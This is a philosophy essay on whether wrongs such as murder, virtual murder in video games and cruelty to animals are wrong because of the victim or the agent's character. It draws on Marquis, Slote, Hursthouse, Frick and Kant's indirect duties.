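# Is Harm Wrong Because of the Victim or the Perpetrator's Character? The Corruption Argument and Virtual Harm

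## Four cases that separate the victim from the perpetrator

Moral philosophers agree that murder is wrong but disagree about why. The common answer is that the victim loses their life and everything that would have been in it. Some philosophers instead place all or part of the wrong in the killer's motive, or in the character of a person who could do such a thing. The disagreement makes little practical difference for ordinary murders, which usually involve both a victim and a wicked motive, but it matters a great deal when an act has no victim. Violent video games are the best-known example, since players stab and shoot human figures that feel nothing. If murder is wrong only because of what it does to the victim, it is hard to see what could be wrong with killing an image. If the killer's character also matters, the player may be doing something wrong. Critics of violent games have often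 argued that cruelty in play corrupts whoever commits or enjoys it. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, used a form of this argument against cruelty to animals.

Looking at acts that involve only a victim or only a killer helps show how much of the wrong depends on each.

In case A, a man kills his aunt to inherit her money. In case B, a careful doctor who wants only to make his patient well gives her an injection that kills her. He had checked the label on the vial, but someone at the factory had put the wrong one on. In case C, a man who hates his neighbour creeps into the neighbour's bedroom and stabs a dummy under the blanket, believing it is the neighbour, who is away. In case D, a player makes his character stab a bystander in a video game. The player knows that the bystander is only an image and that no other person controls it.

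| Case | Victim? | Bad motive? |
|---|---|---|
| A: a man kills for money | Yes | Yes |
| B: a careful doctor kills by an honest mistake | Yes | No |
| C: a man stabs a dummy he believes is his neighbour | No | Yes |
| D: a player stabs a figure he knows is only an image | No | Disputed |

The nephew and the doctor each leave someone dead, so any moral difference between them has to come from the men themselves. The nephew and the man in the bedroom both set out to kill, but they differ in what happened to their intended victims. Most people would not call the doctor a murderer, and they judge an attempted murder to be nearly as bad as a murder, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2020) observes in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*. How much those verdicts prove is open to argument. The "No" beside case C also needs qualifying, because although nobody is stabbed and the neighbour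 loses nothing, he might well feel he had grounds for complaint if he heard about it.

The player in case D resembles the man in the bedroom in that each drives a blade into a human shape and no one is hurt. But the man in the bedroom believes he is killing somebody and means to do it, while the player knows there is nobody to kill and so cannot mean to kill the bystander. An actor who stabs a dummy in a rehearsal knows the same thing, and nobody thinks worse of him for it. Much of the dispute over violent games is about whether the player is morally closer to the actor or to the man in the bedroom.

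### Victims, wrongs and duties

On a victim-based account, an act is wrong because of what it does to the person acted on, while on an agent-based account it is wrong because of the motives or character of the person who acts. Suppose a woman lies to her brother about the date of their father's funeral, and he misses it. On a victim-based account, her lie is wrong because it made him miss the funeral. On an agent-based account, it is wrong because it was spiteful and dishonest. Someone who holds the agent-based view can accept that the brother suffered but denies that his suffering explains why the lie was wrong. On a mixed view, both the effect on him and her motives or character count.

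Agent-based accounts belong to virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that puts a person's character at the centre of morality. Goerger (2017), in *Value, violence, and the ethics of gaming*, gives the example of a lie, which on this view is wrong because dishonesty is a vice. Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, point out that a virtue ethicist may object to a lie because lying will in time make the liar dishonest, or because the lie expresses dishonesty the liar already has. Only the first objection depends on predicting how the liar's character will change, which they think is hard because characters form over many years and under many influences.

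Whether something can be a victim depends on what kind of thing it is. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Kicking a dog hurts it because it is sentient, whereas a teddy bear feels nothing when kicked. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A child has moral status, but the child's bicycle does not, even though wrecking it would be wrong.

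Sentience and moral status are distinct, but many philosophers tie them together. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) allows that sentience may be enough to make something a "moral patient", meaning a thing with moral status. Miyahara and Shimizu report that the converse claim, that nothing without sentience has moral status, is widely accepted though somewhat controversial. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) explains that, for Kant, only rational beings have direct moral status. Such a being is an end in itself, whose value commands the respect of every rational agent. Kant's view therefore excludes animals, while a standard based on sentience includes them. Neither gives any standing to a dummy or a figure on a screen, so cases C and D count as cases without a victim.

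To wrong someone is to do a wrong to that person in particular, who then has a complaint. A borrower who refuses to repay a loan wrongs the lender, who may demand an apology along with the money. A person can also act wrongly without wronging anyone. A drunk man who drives home along an empty road acts wrongly, but nobody can complain that he wronged them.

An indirect duty concerns how we treat one thing but is owed to someone else or to ourselves. For example, a guest owes it to the host not to smash the host's vase. Kant thought our duties concerning animals were indirect. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* explains that, in his view, cruelty to an animal shows bad character or encourages it to grow, and so conflicts with each person's duty to perfect themselves morally. A man who beats his dog therefore wrongs himself, not the dog. Many readers find this hard to accept as an account of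 why beating a dog is wrong, but the idea is clearly useful to anyone who wants to condemn an act that really has no victim.

### Virtual acts and virtual murder

A virtual act is something a person does within a simulation, such as making their character rob a shop. It is purely virtual if the person does it to a simulated character that no other person controls. Robbing a shopkeeper controlled by the game's software is purely virtual. Robbing another player's character is different, because that player may lose things that took weeks to collect, and may mind. Some writers use "virtual act" to mean only purely virtual acts. Ali (2015), in *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, for example, counts something as a virtual act only if the computer controls the character it is done to.

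The philosopher Morgan Luck proposed the usual definition of virtual murder in 2009. A player commits virtual murder when he directs his character to kill another character in circumstances that would make the killing murder if the game were real. In most war games, a player whose soldier shoots an enemy soldier has killed virtually but has not committed virtual murder, because a soldier who did the same in a real battle would not ordinarily be a murderer.

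Luck added conditions to keep the discussion on plain cases, and the legal scholar John Danaher lists them in *The Gamer's Dilemma*. The victim is a computer-controlled character who represents an adult human being and does not come back to life. The player is a mentally competent adult, and his character is also an adult. Danaher's example is killing pedestrians in *Grand Theft Auto*, a series of crime games in which players often kill passers-by for no gain. The player in case D does the same sort of thing. Assuming his bystander was no threat to him and does not come back to life, he commits virtual murder, and his act is purely virtual.

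The definition of virtual murder describes what the act would be if the game were actual. It doesn't settle whether the act is wrong, and it leaves the player's reasons for the killing almost entirely open. The dispute over case D begins with those reasons.

Goerger doubts that an ordinary player has a bad motive. People who commit real violence almost always do it to harm someone. Players need not want to harm anybody, and Goerger thinks it is unclear whether they could even sensibly want to harm something they know is a picture. They want entertainment, and the simulated violence provides it.

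Ali imagines a man who fantasises about murder and plays *Uncharted*, whose hero, the treasure hunter Nathan Drake, kills mostly in self-defence. The man notices that he looks like Drake. He mutes the sound, skips the story and plays solely to act out his fantasies. Ali concludes that this man commits virtual murder, even though Drake, in the story, is still defending himself. An ordinary player could press the same buttons in the same order without committing virtual murder.

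In *The resonance of violence*, the philosopher Christopher Bartel uses the analogy of tearing up a photograph of someone you hate. This doesn't injure the person, but the malice is real, and Bartel thinks the act is wrong. Danaher made a related point in *The Ethics of Virtual Rape* (2014), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, where he argued that people have real reactions to fictional events in a game. A player who enjoys a virtual rape is really enjoying himself, just as a person who laughs at a racist joke is really amused.

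These views conflict less than they seem to. Goerger's remarks fit a player who stabs the bystander to see what the game will do, or because the bystander is in the way. Ali's fantasist has a different motive for the same act. The description of case D doesn't specify the motive, so two players who fit it equally well might deserve quite different judgements. Bartel's photograph also differs from case D because it shows a real person, who is the object of the hatred, while the bystander represents nobody real.

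### The corruption argument and its versions

Anyone who thinks the player in case D does wrong must explain the wrong by something other than an injury to the bystander. According to the corruption argument, an act without a victim is wrong, or there is reason to restrict it, because of how it affects the agent's character or what it shows about that character. The name covers three versions of the argument.

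In the causal version of the argument, simulated cruelty makes people crueller to real beings. In the revealing version, it shows a bad character that is already there. In the constitutive version, enjoying simulated cruelty is itself an exercise of vice, whatever its consequences.

Suppose the player in case D stabs bystanders with relish every evening for a year, then sells his console, and never in his life treats a real person badly. The causal version gives no ground for criticising him, at least in hindsight. Someone who held the revealing version could still say that he was cruel all along but lacked the nerve or opportunity to act on it, though this would be hard to confirm. On the constitutive version, his good behaviour afterwards doesn't matter, because he was exercising a vice every evening he played. Rebecca Davnall's *Immoral Acts in Virtual Worlds* likewise separates the question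 of whether playing a violent game is wrong from the question of whether it makes people more violent.

Writers sometimes run the revealing and constitutive versions together, which is easy to do because both concern what the agent is like now. Sparrow gives the revealing version when he writes that cruelty to robots "may reveal us to be cruel", but he then adds that the dispositions and emotions involved are enough to make the act vicious, which is closer to the constitutive version. The revealing version treats the act as evidence about the agent, and that evidence can mislead, whereas the constitutive version holds that the enjoyment is itself the fault.

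Judging a person's character is also different from judging what he did. A man who pulls a child out of a river to get into the newspapers has done the right thing for a poor reason. On Luck's "argument from moral character", a virtual act is permissible if and only if it leaves the player's character unharmed. Danaher suspects that this argument mixes questions of right and wrong with questions of good and bad. The same worry applies to any corruption argument that moves from "this shows something bad about him" to "he ought not to do it", and more strongly to one that concludes "the law should stop him".

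The causal version has the most names. Sparrow calls it the "cruel habits" argument and traces its most famous statement to Kant. Miyahara and Shimizu call it the "moral cultivation argument", which they contrast with a "moral character argument" that includes both the revealing and the constitutive versions. Goerger uses "contamination thesis" for the claim that violent play has a direct and harmful effect on real life. These names are not exact synonyms. Goerger's covers damage to both the player's behaviour and his character, and a person's character might get worse without affecting anyone else. Sparrow keeps the cruel habits argument separate from virtue ethics, while Miyahara and Shimizu include it in virtue ethics.

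Writers on animals usually call the corruption argument the "brutalisation argument". DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, an article from a German reference centre for ethics in the life sciences, notes that this reasoning lay behind early animal protection laws, and illustrates it with William Hogarth's 1751 prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty*. Their central figure, Tom Nero, lives among people who are routinely cruel to animals. He torments animals himself, later commits a murder, and is hanged, after which anatomists dissect his corpse.

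## Whether murder is wrong because of the victim or the killer

Most people would explain why murder is wrong by starting with the victim. Philosophers who also start there disagree about whether the killer wrongs the victim by causing pain, thwarting the victim's desires, violating a right, or taking away the rest of the victim's life. An ordinary murderer does all of these at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters.

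A painless killing that nobody notices helps separate the two explanations. In one hypothetical case, a hermit lives contentedly alone in the mountains, with no family or friends who would miss him. One night a stranger pipes an odourless gas into his hut, and he dies without waking. Almost everyone would call this murder, and few would think it much less bad than a murder in a city street.

### What the hermit loses

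The hermit felt no pain. If killing were wrong only because it hurts, the stranger would have done nothing wrong, and any murderer could avoid doing wrong by using an anaesthetic first. Nobody grieved for the hermit either. Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, mentions hermits because the loss to friends and relatives cannot explain what is wrong with killing someone who has none.

Even if the hermit felt nothing and nobody missed him, the wrong need not lie in the stranger, because people can lose things without noticing. A thief who empties the bank account of a man in a coma leaves the man poorer, even if he never wakes up. Marquis argues that if an accident knocked him unconscious for a month, and someone killed him before he came round, he would still be a victim. So the hermit's death counts against the idea that murder is wrong because it hurts, but it doesn't support the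 agent-based account.

Perhaps the stranger wronged the hermit by frustrating his desires, since people strongly want to go on living and a killer defeats that desire along with nearly all their others. Marquis objects that we think it seriously wrong to kill people who lack the desire to live, such as those who are asleep, tired of life or suicidal. Sleepers are a weak example, since a man can still want to finish building a wall while he is asleep. Suicidal people are a better one. If the hermit had been in a despair that would have lifted by spring, he would not have wanted to live that night, but the stranger would still have done him a terrible wrong by killing him.

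Marquis also thinks the desire account is backwards. We want to live because life is good, and it isn't good merely because we want it. If it were, a woman with a fatal illness could remove her misfortune entirely by taking a pill that stopped her wanting to live. Some philosophers speak of interests rather than desires, but this helps only if a person can have an interest in something he doesn't currently want. In that case the despairing hermit had an interest in living because his life was going to be good, which is nearly Marquis's own view.

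Marquis argues that killing is wrong primarily because it takes from the victim all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of his life, including things he doesn't yet value but would have come to value. The hermit lost his wall, his mornings on the mountain, and perhaps a love of music he would have discovered at sixty. Marquis finds support in the attitude of people dying of cancer or AIDS, who think their early death is bad for them because of the years they will not have. He adds that his account explains why we rank murder among the worst crimes, since hardly any other takes as much from its victim.

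He also considers whether the wrong might lie in interrupting a life already under way, and asks whether a patient's recent past matters. If a patient has spent months in a coma or in agony but will recover and live well, it is wrong to kill him. If he faces nothing but pain that no one can relieve, and begs to die, his happy past doesn't make killing him wrong, although there may be other reasons against it. In both cases, only the patient's future affects whether killing him is wrong.

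Marquis developed this account to argue that abortion is seriously wrong because a typical foetus also has a future of the kind that adults value. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, often by denying that a foetus has the same relation to its future as a sleeping adult has to his. The hermit is an adult, so the account can explain why murdering him is wrong whichever side is right about abortion.

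An ancient objection to any account of this kind comes from Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because once it comes we are no longer there to suffer from it. If he was right, the hermit lost nothing. The usual answer is that the hermit's life contained much less of what was good for him than the longer life he would have had, and that this is a loss even if he is in no bad state afterwards. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* has a chapter on why and how far death harms the person who dies. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005), a discussion of the book, treats it as natural to suppose that this harm is at least part of what makes killing so objectionable.

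Other objections concern how much the victim loses. A man of ninety has fewer years left than a man of twenty, yet few people think it much less wrong to murder him. We also can't decide whether a killing is wrong simply by adding up lost futures. In *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, Frick discusses a familiar example in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him would save more futures than it ends, but most philosophers who don't judge acts by their results alone think it would be wrong.

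An appeal to rights deals better with both examples. The old man, the young man and the man on the bridge all have the same right not to be killed, and the hermit keeps that right while he is asleep or in despair. But the appeal doesn't explain why people have this right, or why it is so much more stringent than their right to their furniture. The obvious answer is that a killer takes so much from them. Marquis can accept this combination of rights and loss, since he claims only that the loss of a valuable future is enough to make a killing presumptively wrong, not that it is the only reason killing is wrong.

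### Starting from the killer

Michael Slote starts with the person acting rather than the victim. Slote (1995), in *Agent-Based Virtue Ethics*, proposed a test of right action. As Swanton (2001) states it in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, an action is right if and only if it expresses a virtuous motive, or at least does not express a vicious one. Slote later developed the idea in a book, *Morals from Motives*. Athanassoulis (2002), in a review with the same title, reports that the highest motive in the book is universal benevolence, and that the bad ones include malice and indifference to humanity. Slote thinks these motives are good or bad in themselves, so malice is bad even if it leads to nothing and breaks no rule.

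The stranger in the mountains fails this test too. He may have killed the hermit out of hatred, for his savings, or to see whether the gas would work, but in each case he gave the hermit's life little or no weight. Both accounts imply that the killing was wrong, so the example can't show which account is correct.

Slote's view has more trouble with killers who have kind motives. Suppose the stranger mistook the hermit's solitude for misery and killed him out of pity. The hermit lost exactly what he would have lost if a thief had killed him. Slote can reply that anyone who really cared about the hermit would have found out how he felt, so the pity was not truly benevolent. That is a fair answer here, because the stranger could have asked him. But Swanton points out that ignorance is not always arrogant. Some people do everything a caring person could do and still get it wrong, like the doctor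 in case B, who trusted a false label.

In 1991 Rosalind Hursthouse, another leading virtue ethicist, proposed that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person in the same situation would do it. In 1996 she changed this to what such a person would "characteristically" do, since even good people sometimes act out of character. Suppose a man hands in a lost purse purely to spite his sister, who hoped to keep it. Hursthouse would call the act right despite his bad motive, because an honest person would have done the same, while Slote would call it wrong because of his spite. Hursthouse's test therefore isn't an agent-based account in the strict sense, because it ignores the motives of the person acting.

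Her test rules out gassing the hermit, since no virtuous person would do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), an honest person has a strong reason not to make certain statements, namely that they would be lies. Similarly, a kind person's reason to leave the hermit alone is presumably that he would otherwise lose his life. It would be very odd if the reason were that killing him would be out of character for her. The encyclopedia records the general objection that even if virtue picks out all and only the right acts, it may not be what makes them right. Slote himself made a related argument, that if virtuous people perceive what is right, it must already be right before they choose it. This was one of his reasons for basing everything on motives instead.

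### Whether killing is wrong because it brutalises the killer

Marquis considers a cruder way of locating the wrong in the killer, the claim that killing is wrong because it brutalises the person who does it. He answers that being brutalised by killing means growing used to doing something hideously immoral. Killing must therefore already be immoral, so the brutalisation cannot be what makes it wrong.

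The argument depends on what we mean by brutalising someone. A medical student may faint at her first operation and go straight to lunch after her fiftieth. She has become used to seeing people cut open, but nobody says surgery has brutalised her, because there is nothing wrong with surgery. Growing used to killing is a corruption only if killing ought to horrify us. Anyone who says killing is wrong because it corrupts the killer is therefore assuming what they set out to explain. Marquis makes a related objection to Kant's claim that people who are hard towards animals become hard towards other people.

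Saying that killing is wrong because it makes people more likely to do other bad things, such as robbing and beating, avoids the circularity but is far too weak an explanation. If the stranger had gassed the hermit and died of a heart attack on his way down the mountain, before his character had time to get any worse, he would still have committed murder. Even when a killer does go on to rob and beat people, it would be strange to think that this was the main thing wrong with the killing.

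Marquis's argument works against the view that murder is wrong because of its effect on the killer, but not against Slote, who makes no claim about effects. On his view, the stranger's malice or indifference was there before the killing and was bad in itself. We can see that there is something ugly about hating a man and wanting him dead without first establishing that killing is wrong. This is the best reply available to the agent-based account, and it avoids the circularity.

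But wanting a man dead is malicious only because death would be bad for him. Malice is a wish for something bad to happen to someone, so we can't say what makes a motive malicious without mentioning what the other person would lose. The same goes for indifference. The nephew in case A might have had no ill will towards his aunt and been just as happy if she had given him the money. His attitude is wrong because her life mattered less to him than her money.

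Slote can accept all this. He can agree that death is bad for the victim and deny only that this is what makes the killing wrong. On his account, the killing is wrong because the motive is bad, and the motive is bad because the killer either wanted the victim to lose his life or didn't care whether he did. It is simpler to say that the victim's loss explains both why the killing is wrong and why the motive is bad. Hurka defends a general view of this kind in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, on which right action and virtue are each related, in different ways, to some more basic moral concept. Neither defines the other, though they usually go together.

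### The nephew, the doctor and the man with the dummy

The verdicts on cases A to C are easiest to compare side by side.

| Case | What the victim lost | Slote's test (the agent's own motives) | Hursthouse's test (what a virtuous person would do) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a man kills his aunt for money | The rest of her life | Wrong | Wrong |
| B: a careful doctor kills by an honest mistake | The rest of her life | Right | Right |
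| C: a man stabs a dummy he believes is his neighbour | Nothing | Wrong | Wrong |

The nephew's murder is wrong on every account, but his greed can't fully explain why. Another nephew, equally greedy, might bring his aunt flowers every Sunday in the hope of a legacy. Slote would say that this nephew cares enough about his aunt not to kill her, and perhaps he does. But if he is only afraid of prison, the main difference between the two men is that one has killed his aunt.

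The doctor acted out of concern for his patient, so on Slote's test he acted rightly. He also passes Hursthouse's test, because a virtuous doctor would have trusted the label. Swanton, who is also a virtue ethicist, rejects verdicts like these. She argues that if a wise and well-meaning official brings in a policy that turns out to be an environmental disaster, the policy was not right. On her account, an act counts as benevolent only if it hits the target of benevolence, and the doctor failed to make his patient well. Swanton can still say he isn't to blame, because she distinguishes wrong acts from blameworthy ones.

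The man with the dummy fails both tests of character, though his neighbour is asleep and unharmed in another town. Most people would accept those tests and agree that the doctor is no murderer. Cases B and C alone would therefore favour the agent-based account. But when people excuse the doctor and condemn the man with the dummy, they may be judging the men themselves rather than what either did to anyone.

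Varying the number of victims helps to separate judgements about the killer from judgements about the wrong done to his victims. Suppose a man who hates the people of a certain village leaves a time bomb in its hall, without caring how many will be inside. In one version the blast kills a caretaker, and in another it kills ten people at a meeting. His motive and his act are the same in both. An agent-based philosopher could count ten separate murders as ten wrong acts, but here there is only one act. Slote might say that the second version is a worse event but not a worse act, which is reasonable as a judgement of the bomber. But each of the ten people he killed had a claim against him that didn't depend on the other nine, and a description of his hatred leaves those claims out.

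The agent-based account has had the most trouble with the opposite case, in which someone does the right thing from malice. In the standard example, from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a prosecutor has a duty to try to convict a defendant and does so out of malice. According to van Zyl's *In defence of agent-based virtue ethics*, Slote accepts that this man acts wrongly. Slote adds that the prosecutor still has a duty to prosecute, because dropping the case would also express a bad motive, a lack of concern for doing his job.

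Michael Brady, a critic of Slote, found a paradox here. The prosecutor has a duty to prosecute because it would be wrong not to. But given his malice it would also be wrong to prosecute, so by the same reasoning he has a duty not to. Whether he ought to prosecute seems to depend on his motive.

Van Zyl tries to repair the account by separating advice from assessment. A person ought to do what a virtuous person would characteristically choose, but his act is right only if his motive is good, or at least not vicious. The prosecutor therefore ought to prosecute, but acts wrongly if he does so from malice. This is consistent, but it means that the prosecutor's own motives no longer determine what he ought to do, only how we should assess what he does. *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* finds other recent repairs inadequate as well. Another difficulty is that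 people cannot summon motives at will. If the prosecutor cannot stop hating the defendant, it is hard to see how he can have an obligation to prosecute out of public spirit.

Suppose a police marksman shoots a gunman who is about to murder a hostage, when nothing less would save her. He has hated the gunman since they were at school and enjoys pulling the trigger. We may think badly of him for that, and his superiors might take away his rifle. But few people would say that he should have let the hostage die, or that his hatred made the shot murder. Like a man who saves a child to get into the newspapers, he does the right thing for a bad reason. The utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill also distinguished between whether an act is right and whether its motive is good.

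### Who is owed an apology

If murder is wrong because of the killer's character, it is unclear why he should owe anything to the victim's family in particular. Someone who is wronged has a complaint against the wrongdoer. Frick adds that the victim may resent or forgive the wrongdoer, who has reason to apologise, make amends and feel guilty towards the victim. A killer cannot apologise to his victim, but he can ask the family to forgive him, and it would be odd for him to ask a stranger instead.

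An agent-based philosopher would naturally say that a killer owes his apology to the person he hated, because hatred is directed at someone. That works for some murders, but not for killings out of indifference. Frick takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and imagines two drivers, Lara and Ursula, who are equally drunk and equally careless of everyone else on the road. Each has a two per cent chance of killing someone. Lara gets home safely, and Ursula runs over a child. Ursula's attitude to this child was no different from her attitude to the children in the next street. She should ask this child's parents for forgiveness, rather than any other parents, only because she killed their child.

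Apology and compensation don't always go together. Frick borrows another example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker owes the owner for the furniture, but it would be out of place to beg forgiveness. Frick thinks this is because the owner couldn't rightly have refused if the hiker had been able to ask him. On Frick's account, someone wrongs a person if he infringes a right of hers in a way that she could permissibly and rationally have refused. The hermit could have refused the gas, and the aunt could have refused to die for her nephew's benefit.

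Frick also distinguishes apologies that ask for forgiveness from those that explain why none is necessary, as when a man apologises for missing lunch and explains that his mother had a heart attack. The doctor in case B would surely tell his patient's husband how sorry he was, and he would have to explain about the label. It is less clear whether he would also need to be forgiven.

### Attempted murder

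A victim-based account leaves out what an attempted murder has in common with a successful one. A second man might hate his neighbour, creep into the bedroom and stab the shape under the blanket, as the man in case C does, but with the neighbour at home. The two men have the same plan and the same hatred, and they make the same movement with the knife. Whether each man stabs a person or a dummy depends on whether his neighbour happens to be away.

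The man who found the dummy did something seriously wrong. The neighbour's losses can't explain why, because they were negligible, so the explanation has to include what the man was trying to do. A defender of the victim-based account can correctly point out that this explanation still refers to a victim's loss, since the man was trying to take away a person's future. But that loss existed only in his intentions, so facts about the agent do explain how an act can be gravely wrong when it harms nobody.

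The attacker's character doesn't necessarily explain why attempted murder is wrong. A man who wishes every night that his neighbour were dead, but never acts on it, also has an ugly character, yet we don't treat him like a man who tries to kill his neighbour. An attempt is wrong because someone decided to kill and acted on the decision. His character may explain the decision and help us predict what else he might do.

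Blame also seems to depend on the agent. Under what Nagel called the Control Principle, we can't morally assess people for what they don't control, and neither man controlled whether the neighbour was at home. The philosopher Susan Wolf writes that "equal fault deserves equal blame." On that view, the two men are equally to blame. Yet it's hard to believe that they did equally terrible things, and Frick offers a way to keep both judgements. His examples concern risk, but his account also fits attempts.

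Frick argues that how badly someone has wronged a person depends largely on what actually happened to that person and much less on what might have happened. Ursula violated the child's right not to suffer physical harm. Lara violated no one's right of this kind, though she may have wronged the people along her route by exposing them to danger, which is minor compared with Ursula's wrong. Bad luck made Ursula's wrong far graver than Lara's, but it did not make her a worse person. A wrong is something one person does to another, so its gravity depends partly on what happened to the other person.

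Frick adds a third driver, Rita, who is so drunk that she has a forty per cent chance of killing someone, but she gets home without hurting anyone. Rita is more at fault than Ursula, yet the parents of a child Rita endangered have less to resent than the parents of the child Ursula killed. So resentment can't depend on fault alone. Some philosophers think that blaming someone consists in resenting them or changing one's relationship with them. On that view, Ursula is more to blame than Lara, and the man who stabbed his neighbour is more to blame than the one who stabbed a dummy. Frick can accept either understanding of blame, because the extra blame comes from what the victim suffered and doesn't imply extra fault.

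The neighbour in case C has some complaint as well. The attacker broke into his bedroom with a knife, which wronged him even if he slept elsewhere that night. Even if there had been no break-in and the dummy had been lying on the attacker's own lawn, the neighbour could reasonably refuse ever to speak to him again. Perhaps people have a right that others not try to kill them, and the attacker violated it. But the neighbour survived, and it would be strange to say he suffered the same wrong as someone who was killed. The wrong to him is much smaller than the attacker's fault, so that fault can't consist only in having wronged him.

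### Wronging and blame together

These results favour a mixed view, in which the victim and the agent explain different things. The nephew wronged his aunt by taking away the rest of her life, which she had a right to keep. His greed explains why we blame him as we do, but not why she has a complaint. The man with the dummy shares a murderer's intent, but most of what makes murder a wrong to the victim is missing from his case.

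The man in case C acts wrongly almost without a victim, but it is also possible to wrong a victim while acting permissibly. Frick changes the trolley example so that enough people are on the track to make it permissible to push the large man off the bridge. Even then, he argues, whoever pushed the man would have wronged him. The man had no duty to agree to his own death, however many lives it saved, and it would be grotesque to tell his family that there was nothing to forgive.

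Philosophers who hold the mixed view can disagree about whether a bad motive only adds to the killer's blame or is a second wrong alongside the wrong to the victim. The marksman's case suggests that it only adds to the blame, since his hatred didn't make the shot wrong. Attempted murder suggests that there is sometimes a second wrong, because trying to kill someone is itself wrong. Both suggestions can be right if the second wrong is setting out to kill without justification, not the feelings that accompany it.

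The doctor's case raises the strongest objection to the mixed view. A boulder that rolled onto the hermit's hut and killed him would take from him everything the stranger took, but it would not wrong him. So wronging requires someone who is responsible for the loss. The doctor killed his patient, and she lost as much as the aunt did, yet many people would hesitate to say that he wronged her. On a literal reading of Frick's account he did, because she had a right not to be poisoned and could have refused the injection. But Frick also ties wronging to damage in the relationship between two people, and a husband who had heard about the label might have no grounds to resent the doctor. If the doctor didn't wrong his patient and the nephew did wrong his aunt, then the nephew's fault seems to be part of what makes his act a wronging, and facts about the agent would explain more than blame.

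The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that whether a killer wrongs his victim depends on his motives. One killer acts from greed, another from hatred, and a third gives a fatal injection because he was too lazy to read the label, and each of them wrongs the person he kills. Their motives differ, but none of them has an excuse. An agent-based philosopher may reply that laziness about labels is a kind of indifference to the patient, and so a bad motive. But whether a doctor has an excuse depends on what he knew and how careful he was, and a bad man can be careful. A doctor who despised his patient and treated her only for the fee would have the same excuse as the doctor in case B if he had checked the label just as thoroughly.

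## Cruelty to animals as a fault of character

A murdered person has a complaint against the killer, so the killer's character can only partly explain the wrong. Kant thought that cruelty to animals was different, because an animal has no complaint. In his view, whatever is wrong with tormenting a dog must lie in the man who does it or in what he may go on to do to other people. Boonin-Vail, in *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, traces this idea at least as far back as Thomas Aquinas, and mentions a medieval story that the Athenians condemned a child for blinding crows because they expected him to be cruel to men one day.

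### Why a dog has no complaint

Kant discussed animals in a few pages of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) and in his lectures on ethics, which survive as his students' notes. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (Baranzke, 2004) gives more weight to the discussion in the book because it is the only one Kant published himself.

Kant starts from the idea that a duty to a person is moral constraint by that person's will. A lender, for example, can demand repayment or cancel the debt. So whoever binds us must be a person, meaning a being with reason and a will, who can have duties as well as impose them. Kant adds that we must be able to meet this person in experience. Dogs, trees and rocks are not persons, and we cannot meet God or the angels in experience, so only human beings satisfy both conditions.

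Most people nevertheless believe that they owe something to their dogs. Kant thinks they have fallen into an "amphiboly", confusing one concept with another that resembles it. They have a duty with regard to the dog and mistake it for a duty to the dog. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, compares treating a dog decently to writing a cheque when that is the only way to repay a debt. Writing cheques is not good in itself, and on Kant's theory treating the dog decently is likewise only a means of looking after one's own moral health.

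Kant rejected the view, associated with Descartes, that animals are machines without feelings. Michael Cholbi, in *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, argues that for Kant an animal differs morally from a scrap of paper because it shares our capacity to suffer. Kant writes that a man who is violent to animals "dulls his shared feeling of their suffering", and so gradually uproots a natural disposition that is very useful to morality in his dealings with other people.

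Kant drew some humane conclusions from this. People should kill animals painlessly, and should not work them beyond their strength or put them through agonising experiments merely to satisfy curiosity. They owe gratitude, indirectly, to an old horse or dog for its long service, as if it were a member of the household. But he discusses cruelty in the same paragraph as the wanton destruction of crystals and plants. He thought that smashing a beautiful crystal weakens our disposition to love something apart from any use we have for it, and that cruelty to animals is a worse offence of the same general kind.

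In his lectures, Kant calls animals an "analogue of humanity". A dog that has served its master faithfully has something like merit, and by rewarding it the master practises a duty he has to people. If he has the dog shot because it can no longer serve him, he breaches no duty to the dog, but he damages his own kindly and humane qualities. Kant also cites Hogarth's prints and tells his students that butchers and doctors in England do not sit on juries because the sight of death has hardened them.

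The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer was disgusted by this theory. He complained that, under it, we should feel sympathy for animals only as practice for sympathizing with human beings, which makes animals a "pathological phantom."

### Harm to others or a duty to oneself

Kant's remark about shared feeling can support two different arguments. On the usual reading, which Svoboda's *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms* calls the orthodox interpretation, cruelty to animals is objectionable only because it makes us more likely to mistreat people. This is the causal version of the corruption argument.

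Svoboda objects that the appeal to lost sympathy turns a duty into advice. Kant describes a benefactor who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but who helps them because it is his duty. If that man can do everything morality requires without sympathy, so can a man who has lost his sympathy by kicking dogs. He will find it harder, so it would have been prudent not to kick them, as it is prudent to sleep before an examination. But Kant says that people have a duty to refrain from cruelty to animals, and calls tormenting them "demeaning to ourselves".

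A second objection, which Timmermann quotes from the Kant scholar Allen Wood, is more damaging. If torturing puppies rid people of their aggression and led them to treat one another more kindly, Kant's argument would seem to make torturing puppies a duty. Wood and Timmermann both know that people are not like this, but the objection is that the wrongness of torturing puppies shouldn't depend on that fact about human psychology.

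Baranzke and Svoboda both favour another reading of Kant, on which a person who is cruel to animals breaches a duty to himself even if he never hurts another person. Baranzke argues from the arrangement of Kant's book, which discusses animals among the perfect (strict) duties to oneself, alongside the prohibitions on suicide and lying. If Kant had been concerned with other people's safety, he would have put the subject in the part on duties to others. Baranzke considers the argument about hardening traditional and weak, because showing that cruelty to animals has no effect on how we treat people would refute it.

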